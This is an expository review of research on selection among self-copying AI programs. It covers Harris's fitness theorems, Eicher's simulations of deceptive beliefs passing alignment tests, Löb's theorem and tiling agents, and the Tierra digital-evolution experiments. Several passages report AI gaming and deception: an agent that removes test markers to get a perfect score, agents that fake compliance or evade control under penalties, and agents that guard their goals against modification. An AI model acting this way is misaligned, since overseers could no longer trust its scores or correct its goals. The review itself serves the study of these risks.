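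Suppose program A has a fitness of 2 but all its descendants have a fitness of 1, while program B has a fitness of 1 and all its descendants have a fitness of 1.5. After one generation, A's lineage is twice the size of B's. A's lineage then stops growing, and B's overtakes it in the third generation. A's lineage exponent is 1 and B's is 1.5, so choosing between the two programs by their own fitness would favor the one whose lineage ends up smaller.

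The exponent can't rise from a program to its descendants, because their own descendants also descend from the program. It can fall, and any fall is permanent. One of Harris's examples starts with a program of fitness 1. Each program has two equally likely successors, one better and one worse, by ½ at the first step, ¼ at the second, ⅛ at the third, and so on. A lineage that gets worse at the first step drops to ½, and all later improvements together can add at most another ½, so it can never get past 1, whereas an unbroken run of improvements approaches 2. Branches that got worse at some step may have many members for a while, but in the long run their share of the population goes to zero.

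### When fitness does converge to its maximum

Harris looks for conditions that would guarantee high fitness. If every program has at least a fixed probability η of designing a successor no less fit than itself, long-run growth is at least η times *f*\*, where *f*\* is the upper limit of the fitness that the founder's descendants can reach. Average fitness can still fluctuate forever.

A stronger condition, η-locking, removes the swings. Every program must have a probability of at least η of producing a locked copy of itself, which has the same fitness and produces only further locked copies. If fitness also has a finite upper limit, average fitness converges to *f*\*, and almost the whole population ends up with fitness close to *f*\*.

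The proof compares the growth of locked programs whose fitness is above a threshold *a*, set just below *f*\*, with the growth of all other programs. Some program has a fitness above *a*, and its locked copies multiply by more than *a* in every generation. Programs with a fitness of *a* or less multiply by at most *a*. Unlocked programs above the threshold may do better at first, but at least a fraction η of their successors are locked copies above the threshold. Their other successors therefore grow by a factor of at most (1 − η)*f*\*, which is less than *a* if *a* is close enough to *f*\*. As a result, the locked copies above the threshold take over, and this holds for any threshold below *f*\*.

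The theorem implies that the locked copies' share of the population goes to zero if any descendant of the founder can reach a higher fitness, even though these copies pass on the founder's goal perfectly forever. Locking preserves whichever programs reproduce best, so the founder's goal survives in the long run only if those programs happen to share it.

If fitness has no upper limit, locking no longer guarantees a fit population. Harris constructs a tree in which each new program on the main line is so much fitter than everything before it that its successors far outnumber all the older locked copies. But most of these successors have zero fitness. If η is 10%, almost 90% of the population could be unable to reproduce in any given generation, even though average fitness grows without limit.

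### What the fittest programs are worth to people

In this model, people reward programs for fitness but care about utility. Harris treats each program's utility as random, with a mean μ(*f*) that depends on its fitness, and sums utility over all running programs, weighted by their shares.

Under locking with bounded fitness, if utility has a lower bound and μ(*f*) is bounded and continuous, expected utility converges to μ(*f*\*), the average utility of a program with maximal fitness. This is good only if maximally fit programs are useful. If people reward speed and the fastest agents cut corners, μ(*f*\*) may be low, and expected utility will still converge to it.

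If utility has no lower bound, expected utility can go to minus infinity while fitness converges to its maximum. Harris's example is a utility of log *f*, which is minus infinity for a program with zero fitness, so one such program makes expected utility minus infinity however small its share. Expected utility can also fall gradually. If the share of harmful programs halves in each generation but the harm each does triples, total expected harm grows by half per generation, even though nearly all programs are close to *f*\*. Real harms are perhaps always finite, in which case expected utility eventually converges. But the theorem doesn't limit how long this takes, and a finite harm can be bad enough to make the wait unacceptable.

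### Deception that pays

Harris also considers what happens if a program can gain resources by misleading the people who evaluate it. Each program has a capability part and a deception part, and its fitness is the sum of their contributions. Under locking with bounded fitness, both contributions converge to their highest reachable values, because the sum can reach its maximum only if both parts do. If capability can contribute at most 10 and deception at most 2, the population converges to a fitness of 12. An honest program that does the same work has a fitness of only 10 and is outcompeted.

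This result assumes that capability and deception evolve independently, so that any level of one can occur with any level of the other. If misleading people took computing time away from a program's work, the fittest program might deceive little or not at all. But a good understanding of people probably helps with both honest and dishonest work, in which case selection for capability could increase deception even faster.

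Harris provisionally advises basing reproduction on objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined computing task, because human judgement gives programs an incentive to manipulate people. He concedes that programs might still exploit flaws in the task, a problem known as reward hacking. Lo and Zhao mention an example from the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system whose agents rewrite their own code. One descendant got a perfect score by removing the markers that the test used to detect made-up tool use.

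Lo and Zhao also prove that if an evaluator has the wrong target, agents that try out more variants only reach the wrong behaviour sooner. In their model, the population as a whole still recovers, because real outcomes decide which agents reproduce and a lineage with the right behaviour remains to take over. The recovery can be extremely slow if the wrong target is close to the right one. In Harris's model, people's evaluations can decide which agents reproduce, and when they do, this correction is missing.

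### Eicher's simulations of alignment tests

Eicher's simulations focus on the gap between evaluation and real value. Each model holds a fixed number of beliefs, and each belief has an alignment signal, which is how much it helps on an alignment test, and a true value, which is how good or bad its effects on the world are. Eicher calls a belief deceptive if its signal is positive and its true value is negative, whether or not anything intends to deceive. A model's fitness is the average signal of the beliefs that the test questions happen to activate. Models with higher fitness are more likely to be parents, and at first the offspring are exact copies. Eicher ran 50 simulations for each setting.

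The most important setting is ρ, the correlation between signal and true value across all beliefs. If both follow a normal distribution centred on zero, the share of deceptive beliefs before any selection is

¼ − arcsin(ρ) / 2π,

which is 25% for ρ = 0, about 10% for ρ = 0.8 and zero for ρ = 1. Selection increased the share when the test was uninformative. At ρ = 0, deceptive beliefs made up 34.7% of all beliefs at the end, and average true value was about zero (−0.028). At ρ = 1, there were none, and true value averaged 0.398. Final test scores were almost the same across the whole range, between about 0.39 and 0.43. An evaluator who looked only at the scores couldn't have told a good population from a worthless one. Stronger selection made the population settle sooner but had little effect on where it settled.

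In a more structured version, beliefs come from three clusters. Benign beliefs have a high signal and a high true value, neutral ones are slightly positive on both, and deceptive ones have the same high signal as benign ones but a negative true value. When 10% of the initial beliefs were deceptive, about 32% of the final beliefs were deceptive. When the initial share was 50%, the final share was 55%.

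The jump from 10% to 32% overstates the change, because the two percentages measure different things. The 10% counts beliefs from the deceptive cluster, while the 32% counts every belief with a positive signal and a negative true value. Some neutral beliefs also meet the second definition, since their true values scatter around a number close to zero. The share of deceptive beliefs before selection was therefore probably above 10% by that definition. Selection should still raise the share, because the test favours deceptive beliefs over neutral ones and can't distinguish them from benign ones. As selection removes neutral beliefs, the shares of the other two clusters grow.

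With exact copying, selection can only choose among the models that exist at the start. Eicher next let offspring swap some of their beliefs for random ones from the whole pool. Under strong selection, this mutation raised the average test score from 0.698 to 0.962, but true value didn't improve with it. With mutation, true value was −0.058 under weak selection and −0.083 under strong selection, so stronger selection produced higher scores and, if anything, slightly worse models.

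The last simulations change the test itself. In one scenario, the evaluators keep replacing questions to target beliefs that are common and harmful. This alone lowered true value by 0.060 compared with an unchanging test, though Eicher suggests the drop may be a temporary disruption. In another, the evaluators gradually get better at telling good beliefs from bad ones. The share of deceptive beliefs fell by 4.4 percentage points, but test scores also fell, and the gain in true value (0.048) narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple comparisons. Only the combination of changing questions, improving evaluators and mutation clearly worked, raising true value by 0.122 and cutting the share of deceptive beliefs by 8.7 points with no detectable change in test scores.

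Eicher concludes that no single measure is enough. The simulations support this for the measures he tried, but they don't show that all three are necessary, because he didn't test them in pairs. The finding that better evaluators reduce deception is unsurprising, since the simulation represents them by raising the correlation between signal and true value. The model doesn't explain how evaluators could achieve this improvement, which is the hard part. It also treats beliefs as independent items whose signals average out, which greatly simplifies how a neural network works.

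### What changes if agents can respond

The Price equation holds for any population whose members can be traced to their parents, and Harris's theorems hold for any system that meets their conditions. The forecasts are less robust. Harris notes that the programs in his model don't communicate, form coalitions, merge their code, or adjust the design of their successors to the behaviour of people or other programs. Eicher's models also leave out planning.

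Agents that understand the selection rule could change the outcome even in the simple case with two goals. Agents with the founder's goal might notice that the others reproduce faster, find out how, and adopt the same method without giving up their goal. Both groups would then have a fitness of 1.1, the covariance between goal and fitness would be zero, and the shares would stop changing. But agents whose goals people are trying to eliminate could use the same ability to behave as the rule rewards for as long as their reproduction depends on it, and selection would then change the behaviour people observe without changing the goals behind it.

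A variant's fitness can depend on how common the others are when agents trade with each other or compete for jobs or servers. *Interactive Alignment* (2026) defines a type's fitness as an average over the types it might trade with. A goal that does well only while rare would lose its 10% advantage as it spread, and might never reach a majority.

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models AI lineages that sometimes suffer a failure affecting many instances at once, after which people can restore the instances that have been helpful. Selection can then favour helping people, even though helping uses resources that an instance could have used to copy itself. This works only if people choose accurately enough which instances to restore and the lineages can't easily restore themselves. If people rely on penalties and evaluate agents imperfectly, harsher penalties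 can favour agents that only appear to comply or that evade control. Even when control produces helpful behaviour, selection may gradually undo it once the restrictions end.

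## Can an agent prove that its successor will share its goal?

The programs in Harris's model propose successors without checking what those successors will do. A more capable agent could inspect each successor first and refuse to create any whose goal differs from its own. Its own lineage would then keep its goal, though selection could still change which goals are common. The agent would have to want this, and there is a good argument that capable agents will. It would also need a way to establish what a successor will pursue, which is harder. If the agent requires proof, Löb's theorem (1955) rules out the most obvious method.

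### Why an agent would want its goal to survive

In *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that almost all sufficiently advanced AI systems will protect their utility functions from modification. A utility function gives each possible outcome a number, and the system prefers outcomes with higher numbers. The system uses its current utility function to judge any change to its goal. A future in which its successors pursue something else usually scores badly, because nobody in it is working towards what the system values now.

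Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) turned this argument into a theorem in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*. At every step in their model, an agent can replace its utility function or the policy by which it chooses actions. They conclude that this ability is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the consequences of changing itself and judges them by its current utility function.

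An example with invented numbers shows why both conditions matter. Suppose the founder of the coding agents assigns 1 point to each completed job and −100 points to each breach of the customer-data rule. It can build a strict successor, which would complete 1,000 jobs a month without a breach, or a fast one, whose only goal is to complete jobs and which would complete 1,100 a month with three breaches.

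| How the founder judges | Strict successor | Fast successor | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| By its current goal, with a correct forecast | 1,000 | 800 | Strict |
| By the goal the successor will have | 1,000 | 1,100 | Fast |
| By its current goal, assuming its own behaviour continues either way | 1,000 | 1,000 | Either |

The top row describes what Everitt and colleagues call a "realistic" agent. The middle row describes a "hedonistic" agent, which will adopt any goal that is easier to satisfy. In one of their examples, an agent plays chess through a text interface with a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. A hedonistic agent would use the bug and stop trying to win at chess. The bottom row describes an "ignorant" agent, which doesn't know what a change would do and so may give up its goal by accident.

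Hibbard showed in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) that an agent won't change its utility function if it modifies itself only when its current utility function assigns the change a strict gain in value. Everitt and colleagues later proved the stronger result that every optimal policy of a realistic agent is essentially non-modifying. Neither result requires a penalty for self-modification, so the agent can still rewrite its code to run faster.

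The theorem assumes that the agent has a definite utility function and can use it to evaluate futures. Omohundro's talk *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009) predicts that self-improving systems will first want to clarify their goals, since realistic situations contain conflicts that a simple goal doesn't settle. The coding agent has this problem if its instructions don't specify whether "touch" includes reading. It has to decide before it can compare successors, and that decision may already change its effective goal.

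Some agents may also gain from changing their goals on purpose, and Omohundro allows for such exceptions. For example, an agent may want to deter others with a threat that it would have no reason to carry out if deterrence failed. It could make the threat credible by building a successor that wants to retaliate. The argument therefore establishes a strong tendency rather than a law, and experiments are needed to find out what language models choose when they can influence a successor.

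### An agent that acts only on proof

A realistic agent needs to forecast correctly what its successor will do. If the successor is more capable or will know more, the agent can't work out each of the successor's decisions in advance, so trust has to come from general reasoning about the successor's properties. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) calls this requirement the Vingean principle. In chess, for example, you can be confident that a much stronger player will win without being able to predict the moves.

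Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff tried to make such reasoning exact in a 2013 draft, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. Yudkowsky's announcement, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, describes a tiling agent as one that approves the construction of highly similar agents with similar goals, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. Jürgen Schmidhuber had earlier proposed a related design, the Gödel machine, which rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite raises its expected utility.

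The agents in the 2013 draft reason in a formal system, which is a fixed set of axioms and rules of inference. A computer can check any proof in such a system mechanically. Call the system T, and let "safe" mean "compatible with the founder's goal". The problem then arises as follows:

1. The founder takes an action only after finding a proof in T that the action is safe.
2. It considers building a successor with the same goal, which will also act only on proofs in T.
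3. The founder can't list the successor's future actions. It does know that the successor will take an action *b* only if T proves that *b* is safe.
4. To approve the successor, the founder therefore has to get from "T proves that *b* is safe" to "*b* is safe", for every *b* that the successor might choose.
5. The founder acts only on proofs in T, so it has to justify this inference within T.

The inference is less trivial than it looks. Anyone who uses T presumably believes what T proves, but they can use T without proving in T that T can be trusted. When the founder finds a proof that one of its own actions is safe, it acts without having to prove that T is reliable. It has to make a statement about T's reliability only when another agent will be doing the proving.

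### Löb's theorem

Logicians write □φ for "T proves φ", where φ can be any statement. The founder needs T to prove □φ → φ ("if T proves φ, then φ is true") for every φ of the form "*b* is safe". In 1955 the logician Martin Löb proved that T can do this only in cases where it is useless:

If T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ.

The theorem holds for any system T that contains basic arithmetic and can prove basic facts about its own proofs. Löb's argument uses a self-referring sentence ψ that amounts to "if T proves ψ, then φ". Kurt Gödel had shown how to build such self-referring sentences in arithmetic. The argument then assumes that T proves □φ → φ.

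1. If T proves ψ, then T proves "if T proves ψ, then φ", because this is what ψ amounts to. T also proves "T proves ψ", because it can check the proof line by line. From the two together, T proves φ. T can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves □ψ → □φ.
2. Combining this with the assumption □φ → φ, T proves □ψ → φ.
3. But □ψ → φ is what ψ amounts to, so T has now proved ψ.
4. T can check that proof too, so it proves □ψ. Together with step 2, this gives φ.

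The founder can thus prove "if T proves that *b* is safe, then *b* is safe" only for actions that T already proves safe. It would have to find a safety proof for each of the successor's actions in advance, and if it did that reasoning itself, it would have little reason to build the successor.

The founder cannot assume that its own system is reliable, either. If T had □φ → φ as an axiom for every statement φ, including 0 = 1, then by Löb's theorem it would prove 0 = 1. Everything follows from a contradiction, so T would also prove that every action is safe, including deleting the customer database.

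The founder can't use this method to approve even an exact copy of itself. It has the same problem if it has to decide whether to leave its own reasoning unchanged until tomorrow.

A related problem affects agents that reason about beliefs. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once an agent can form self-referring sentences. Most models of agents in game theory, computer science and philosophy use one of these logics. The inconsistency arises because the agent is also assumed to believe what follows from its beliefs, know what it believes, and believe whatever its logic proves. The paper proposes two logics that avoid the problem, so they must restrict at least one of these abilities or the self-reference.

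### A lineage that runs out of levels

T can't prove its own soundness, but a stronger system can. Let T₀ be ordinary arithmetic, and let T₁ be T₀ plus the axiom □φ → φ for every φ, where the box now means "T₀ proves". These axioms cover proofs in T₀ but not proofs in T₁, so the contradiction doesn't arise. T₂ adds the corresponding axioms for proofs in T₁, T₃ adds them for proofs in T₂, and so on.

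A founder that uses T₁₀ can approve a successor that uses T₉. If T₉ proves an action safe, T₁₀ can conclude that it is safe, and this includes the action of building a successor that uses T₈. The founder therefore doesn't have to examine later generations separately. But every generation uses a weaker system than its parent:

| Generation | System it uses | Successors it can approve |
|---|---|---|
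| Founder | T₁₀ | Those using T₉ or weaker |
| 1 | T₉ | Those using T₈ or weaker |
| 5 | T₅ | Those using T₄ or weaker |
| 9 | T₁ | Those using T₀ |
| 10 | T₀ | None |

The tenth generation can still maintain code, but it can't approve a successor that acts on its own proofs. The limit depends on the number of generations, not the number of agents. If every agent built two successors, the tenth generation would have 1,024 members, and none of them could approve such a successor. With a new generation every three days, the lineage would reach its tenth generation in a month.

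Starting at a higher level allows more generations, but still only a finite number. A founder with a million levels gets a million generations. Mathematicians can also define systems above all the finite levels, indexed by infinite ordinal numbers, but every descending sequence of ordinals is finite. A founder at the first infinite level has to choose a finite level for its successor, and that level limits how many generations can follow.

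The loss of strength from one generation to the next would hardly matter for most practical work. T₁ can prove that T₀ is free of contradictions, which T₀ itself can't prove, but repairing a payments module rarely requires such a proof. The main defect is that the lineage ends for a reason unrelated to anyone's goal.

One commenter on *Walkthrough of the Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* suggests a much simpler rule, under which the parent only has to check that its successor will act only on proofs in T and build only successors that follow the same rule. A lineage can follow this rule forever, and if T is sound, every action it takes will be safe. But the parent would approve successors because they follow the rule, without having proved that building them serves its goal. As the commenter concedes, the rule would also stop the lineage from ever adopting a better logic. That seems tolerable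 for a lineage of coding agents, but it would seriously restrict an agent whose purpose was to design successors that reason better than it does.

### Weaker forms of trust

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's draft also contains a partial solution called parametric polymorphism, in which all generations use the same system. This system replaces the fixed level with a symbol κ, which stands for an unspecified whole number. Roughly, each agent shows that its plan is safe for κ more steps, whatever κ is. If a successor proves the same of its own plan, the parent may rely on that proof for κ − 1 steps. Löb's theorem doesn't apply, because the parent accepts slightly less than its successor proved. The level no longer drops with each generation until it reaches T₀, but the guarantees cover only a finite number of steps, so a goal such as "never touch customer data" has to become "don't touch it for the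 next κ steps".

In *Working through a small tiling result*, Payor (2025) gets basic tiling by having the parent prove that safety proofs will exist in the future, instead of proving safety directly. Payor notes that someone had suggested this 13 years earlier. The approach avoids the inference from "T proves that *b* is safe" to "*b* is safe", which Löb's theorem blocks. People who trust T can make that inference, but the agents still can't make it in general within T.

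Another approach is to reason with probabilities. Demski and colleagues credit Stuart Armstrong with the observation that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. In 2013, Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihaly Barasz described a system that assigns probabilities to statements about its own probabilities. For example, it can be certain that its probability for a statement lies between 0.69 and 0.71 if the true figure is strictly between those limits. It can't always be certain of the exact figure, and this small imprecision keeps self-referring sentences from producing a contradiction. Demski and colleagues add that no real computer could run the system.

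Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues introduced in 2016, is computable, though extremely slow. It treats beliefs about mathematics as prices in a market, where a statement's price is its current probability. Simple trading programs look for patterns in the prices, and the method adjusts the prices so that none of these programs can make unlimited profits at limited risk. If the reasoner systematically overrated its own future judgement, a trader could profit from the error, so over time the prices come to reflect how reliable that judgement is. However, the method's guarantees concern the long run. Demski and colleagues point out that the early beliefs can be almost anything, so an agent that had to approve a successor soon after it started would get little help.

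*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) replaces full certification with approximate trust in a successor over a limited period. An agent could renew this trust repeatedly, but each renewal would be another chance to make a mistake.

### Tiling for agents that weigh probabilities

Demski and colleagues study agents that maximise expected utility and don't need to prove anything before they act. They say a property tiles if agents that have it aren't motivated to change it. Their results concern updateless decision theory, in which an agent does what it would have wanted to commit to before it learned its situation.

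A thought experiment called counterfactual mugging shows why updatelessness helps. A perfect predictor flips a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it gives the agent $100, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. Before the flip, a policy of paying has an expected value of ½ × $100 − ½ × $10 = $45. After seeing heads, an ordinary agent gains nothing by paying, so it refuses. Before the flip, it would therefore have wanted to turn itself into an agent that pays. An updateless agent pays even after seeing heads, so it has no reason to change itself.

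In one version of the theory, the agent chooses its responses to all possible situations at once, which makes the tiling proof very short. If utility depends only on how the agent behaves, and not on how it came to behave that way, then any plan that involves self-modification is worth the same as a plan that produces the same behaviour without it. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because the agent makes a single enormous decision and never has to trust a later self.

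The other version chooses each response separately, while the agent is uncertain about the rest. This is more realistic, but it can lead to a worse outcome. Suppose an agent chooses between a green and a red button twice, with its memory of the first choice erased in between. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing for a mixture. If it expects its other self to press red, it will press red too, so it can end up with $5 when it could have had $10. Demski and colleagues therefore assume that the agent's separate choices fit together. They also assume that each self-modification changes only one response, and that the agent knows its own decision rule. With some further assumptions, they prove that the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

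As the Vingean principle requires, the agent in this proof doesn't know what its later self will do. But it must know, or overestimate, how good the later choice will be, which Demski and colleagues compare to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. The result also allows for ties, so an agent that is indifferent between keeping and changing a response might change it, and such changes could add up over many generations.

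Later work relaxes some of these assumptions. Demski's January 2026 *Understanding Trust Project Update* describes a second paper, *Communication & Trust* (2025), as an incremental improvement. The first paper treats self-modification as a special class of action whose effects are certain, while the second gives every action some chance of disrupting the agent's own reasoning. In *Coherent Care*, a later essay, Demski reports having many ideas for the next tiling theorem but difficulty narrowing them to an achievable step.

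*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* replaces the assumption of perfect foresight with learning. The agent estimates the value of its options in each round, and the apparent advantage of self-modification over the best alternative shrinks to zero on average. The proof requires either extra assumptions about how the agent's decisions affect each other or an agent that keeps trying every option forever, but less and less often. Because the result only concerns the average, an agent could still wrongly prefer to modify itself in rounds 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and one such lapse may be enough for a lineage to lose its goal.

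### Tests in place of proofs

Engineers test a coding agent, watch it work, and extend its permissions if nothing goes wrong. They don't ask it to prove in arithmetic that its actions are safe. Such a proof would need a formal definition of "customer data" and a mathematical model of every server the agent might use, and nobody has either. So one can reasonably object that Löb's theorem limits a kind of agent that nobody plans to build.

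Requiring proof also means rejecting some good successors. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, show that any proof-based check rejects infinitely many improvements, and that no automatic check, with or without proofs, can approve all improvements and nothing else. Their argument constructs a successor that runs a copy of the check on itself, then behaves badly if the check approves it and well if the check rejects it. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about whether a property survives self-modification, and argues that adding AI supervisors doesn't solve the problem, because each supervisor needs checking too. These are worst-case results about checks that must handle every possible program. They don't stop a founder from finding a successor it can approve among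 those that are easy to check.

Time limits rule out the self-checking successor. A check that runs each candidate for at most a thousand steps takes longer than a thousand steps itself, so a candidate that contains the whole check can't finish in time and fails. But Moser and colleagues found that a program can keep passing tests with time limits while its abilities steadily decline. For example, a program might solve all 20 tasks in a set, but too slowly to pass any of them within the limit. Each update makes the program fast enough to pass one task but unable to solve another, slow task. After ten updates, all of which passed the test without any program attempting deception, the test score has risen from 0 to 10 and the number of tasks the program can solve has fallen from 20 to 10.

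Something close to proof is worth aiming for because small risks of failure compound over many handovers. Suppose the founder wants a 95% chance that its goal survives 1,000 handovers, and that handovers fail independently. Each handover then needs about a 99.995% chance of success. To show by testing alone, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is this low, the founder would need about 58,000 tests without a failure, all of them representative of what successors will face. If failures aren't independent, because all generations share a blind spot, the required success rate per handover is lower, but one unlucky situation could then cause the whole lineage to fail at once.

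Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, examined which errors grow. They took the model of Everitt and colleagues and made the agent slightly imperfect, with an error of size ε. The agent discounts the future by a factor γ per step. If each step can yield at most 1 unit of utility, the most it can get is 1/(1 − γ). An agent that makes slightly suboptimal choices can, by step *t*, have modified itself so that it loses up to

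min(ε/γᵗ⁻¹, 1/(1 − γ))

of the utility still attainable from then on. With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the most it can get is 100, and their formulas give these worst-case losses:

| Type of error | Step 1 | Step 500 | Step 920 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly suboptimal choices | 0.01 | 1.5 | 100 |
| Slightly wrong utility function | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Slightly wrong beliefs about the world | 99.5 | 99.5 | 99.5 |

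The growth in the top row comes from discounting. At step 1, the agent values a loss at step 500 at less than 1% of its later size. A choice that seems only 0.01 worse than the best one can therefore lead to a loss of 1.5 later. An agent with a wrong utility function or wrong beliefs makes the best choice according to that function and those beliefs, so it has no reason to drift further. But an error that doesn't grow can still be disastrous from the start, as the bottom row shows. All these figures are worst cases, accurate up to a constant factor, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that a typical agent would do so badly.

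They also assume that nobody can correct the agent, and much of the compounding depends on this. If each successor only has to match its parent to within 1%, a lineage can drift arbitrarily far in small steps that all pass. Using the same imperfect test to compare each successor with an archived copy of the founder, again to within 1%, prevents the deviations from adding up. Moser and colleagues similarly suggest re-evaluating their declining program from time to time with a longer time limit, so that the slow tasks count again and the losses become visible.

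## Experiments with evolving programs: Tierra and Avida

An agent that compares each successor with an archived copy of the founder can catch a change of goal before it spreads. The digital organisms in Tierra and Avida don't make this comparison. They are short programs, and a run can cover thousands of generations, so researchers can often find the exact mutation that caused a lineage to gain or lose an ability.

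### How Tierra works

The ecologist Thomas Ray wanted to start evolution from a program he had written himself. In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, Ray (1991) explains that ordinary machine code is too brittle for this because almost any random change breaks it. He also worried that programs evolving in real machine code might become viruses that would be hard to eradicate. Tierra's programs therefore run only on a virtual computer, in a language he designed to tolerate mutation.

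Tierra's language has 32 instructions, each five bits long, and none of them contains a number. In most machine languages, a jump instruction includes the exact address of its destination. Tierra uses templates instead. Two of the instructions, written here as 0 and 1, do nothing when they run, and programs use short rows of them as labels. If the pattern 0 0 0 1 follows a jump, the computer looks for the nearest 1 1 1 0 and continues from the end of that pattern. Ray borrowed the idea from molecular biology, where one protein binds to another because their surfaces fit together.

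All programs share a memory with room for about 60,000 instructions, which Ray called the soup. Each program has its own simulated processor, and the processors take turns running for a short time. Only the program that owns a block of memory can write to it, but any other program can read and run the code there.

When the soup is about 80% full, a routine called the reaper starts removing programs from the top of a queue. New programs join at the bottom. A program can move up a place when one of its instructions fails, and down a place when it succeeds at either of two difficult instructions. Faulty programs therefore tend to be removed sooner, though the risk of removal also rises with age.

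Tierra flips a random bit in the soup about once for every 10,000 instructions run, and a bit in a new copy about once for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied. Most instructions also misfire occasionally, for example by adding two to a number instead of one. Ray found that a mature population can keep evolving without any of these errors, because some programs copy so sloppily that they move pieces of code from one program to another.

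### Parasites and resistant hosts

Ray started each run with one hand-written program of 80 instructions, called the ancestor. The ancestor finds the labels at its beginning and end, subtracts their addresses to get its length, reserves a free block of that size, and calls a routine that copies its code into the block one instruction at a time. The copy then gets its own processor. The first copy takes 839 steps, and about 375 programs fill the soup, Tierra's shared memory.

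Changing a single bit can produce a parasite. The copying routine has the label 1 1 0 0, and the end of the program has the label 1 1 1 0. If a mutation changes the third symbol of the first label, the two labels become identical. The mutant then measures its length only as far as the copying routine, so it copies only 45 of its 80 instructions and its offspring has no copying routine.

The offspring cannot reproduce by itself. But when it calls the missing copy routine, the computer searches the surrounding memory for the routine's label, usually up to 200 to 400 instructions away. If a full-length program is within range, the offspring uses that program's routine to copy itself, which makes it a parasite. Parasites typically appeared within the first few million instructions of a run.

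In an environment that favours short programs, a parasite has an advantage over its hosts, but only while hosts are common. When hosts become scarce, the parasites' calls fail, the errors move them up the reaper's queue, and the hosts recover. Fitness here depends on how common the other variants are, which Eigen's formula leaves out. This dependence can also preserve variety. When Ray let 20 sizes of host compete without mutation, only the eight smallest were left after 30 million instructions. When he added one type of parasite, 16 sizes were left, including the parasite.

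Hosts evolved resistance to parasites. When Ray placed a 45-instruction parasite between two resistant 79-instruction programs of the same type, the parasite reproduced a little before dying out. A 51-instruction parasite later overcame this resistance, although 14 other types of the same length could not.

Some hosts, which Ray called hyper-parasites, also exploited the parasites. When a parasite runs a hyper-parasite's copying routine, the routine continues into code that loads the hyper-parasite's location and length into the parasite's processor, instead of returning control to the parasite. From then on, that processor copies the hyper-parasite. The parasite's code hasn't changed, so comparing it with its parent's wouldn't reveal that its effective goal, in the limited sense in which a digital organism has one, is now another program's reproduction.

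The hyper-parasites drove the parasites to extinction. Programs with 61 instructions then took over. They could reproduce only next to similar programs, because each relied on its neighbour to pass control back to it. Eventually, cheaters with 27 instructions settled between them and intercepted control as it was passed.

### What the shortest programs had lost

Giving every program the same time slice, whatever its length, favours short programs. In *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*, Ray describes running Tierra under selection for small size at eight mutation rates, for 500 million instructions each. Programs shrank fastest, without putting the population at risk, when mutations affected one in four programs per generation. At the two higher rates, where mutations affected half or all of the programs per generation, the population often died out.

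In repeated runs at the one-in-four rate, programs stopped shrinking at different lengths. The shortest self-copiers had 22 instructions in one run and 27 or 30 in others. The 22-instruction program copied itself in 146 processor cycles, compared with the ancestor's 839, so it was 5.75 times as efficient.

This lineage had lost 58 of the ancestor's 80 instructions. Ray had given the ancestor no abilities beyond reproduction, so evolution had no separate task to remove. The lost code was part of a slower way of reproducing. But some lineages, such as the parasites and the 61-instruction programs, lost even the ancestor's one ability, copying itself without help, when their neighbours could supply the missing part.

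Any extra task would have slowed reproduction. The 22-instruction program uses six cycles for each instruction it copies. Adding ten instructions for a task useful to people would add 60 cycles of copying, so each reproduction would take 206 cycles instead of 146, or 41% longer, not counting the time spent on the task itself. Ray wrote that his algorithms "do no useful work". He planned to insert application code into the programs and reward good results with processor time. Without that reward, any mutant that dropped the application code would copy itself faster.

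Programs can also get longer if time slices grow in proportion to a program's length, because long programs are then at no disadvantage. In such runs, programs about 80 instructions long dominated for at least 178 million executed instructions, and then programs 400 to 800 instructions long replaced them within another one or two million.

Two populations died soon after their most common program length rose from around 400 instructions to between 700 and 1,400. At Tierra's usual rates of copying error, each copy of a program that long would contain between 0.3 and 1.4 flipped bits on average, compared with less than 0.1 for the ancestor. Ray suggested that hardly any program could still copy itself accurately and that the genomes had "melted", as expected beyond an error threshold.

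Ray considered it a strength of Tierra that nobody specifies what counts as success. The programs copy themselves, so what helps a program reproduce depends on the programs around it and changes as they evolve. He also acknowledged the drawback, quoting Cariani's warning that devices with evolving criteria of their own wouldn't be useful for our purposes, because those criteria might diverge from ours.

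### Rewards in Avida

Christoph Adami, Charles Ofria and C. Titus Brown created Avida at the California Institute of Technology in 1993, according to Fortuna, Zaman and colleagues (2013) in *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks*. Each Avida program has its own memory and processor, so it can't use a neighbour's copying routine as Tierra's parasites did. The programs occupy a grid, and a new copy usually goes into a nearby cell and replaces the program there.

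The more important difference is that experimenters can give programs extra processor time for performing tasks the experimenters choose. This puts Avida between the breeder and ecosystem scenarios of Müller and colleagues, because people decide what to reward, but the programs copy themselves and nobody selects which ones reproduce.

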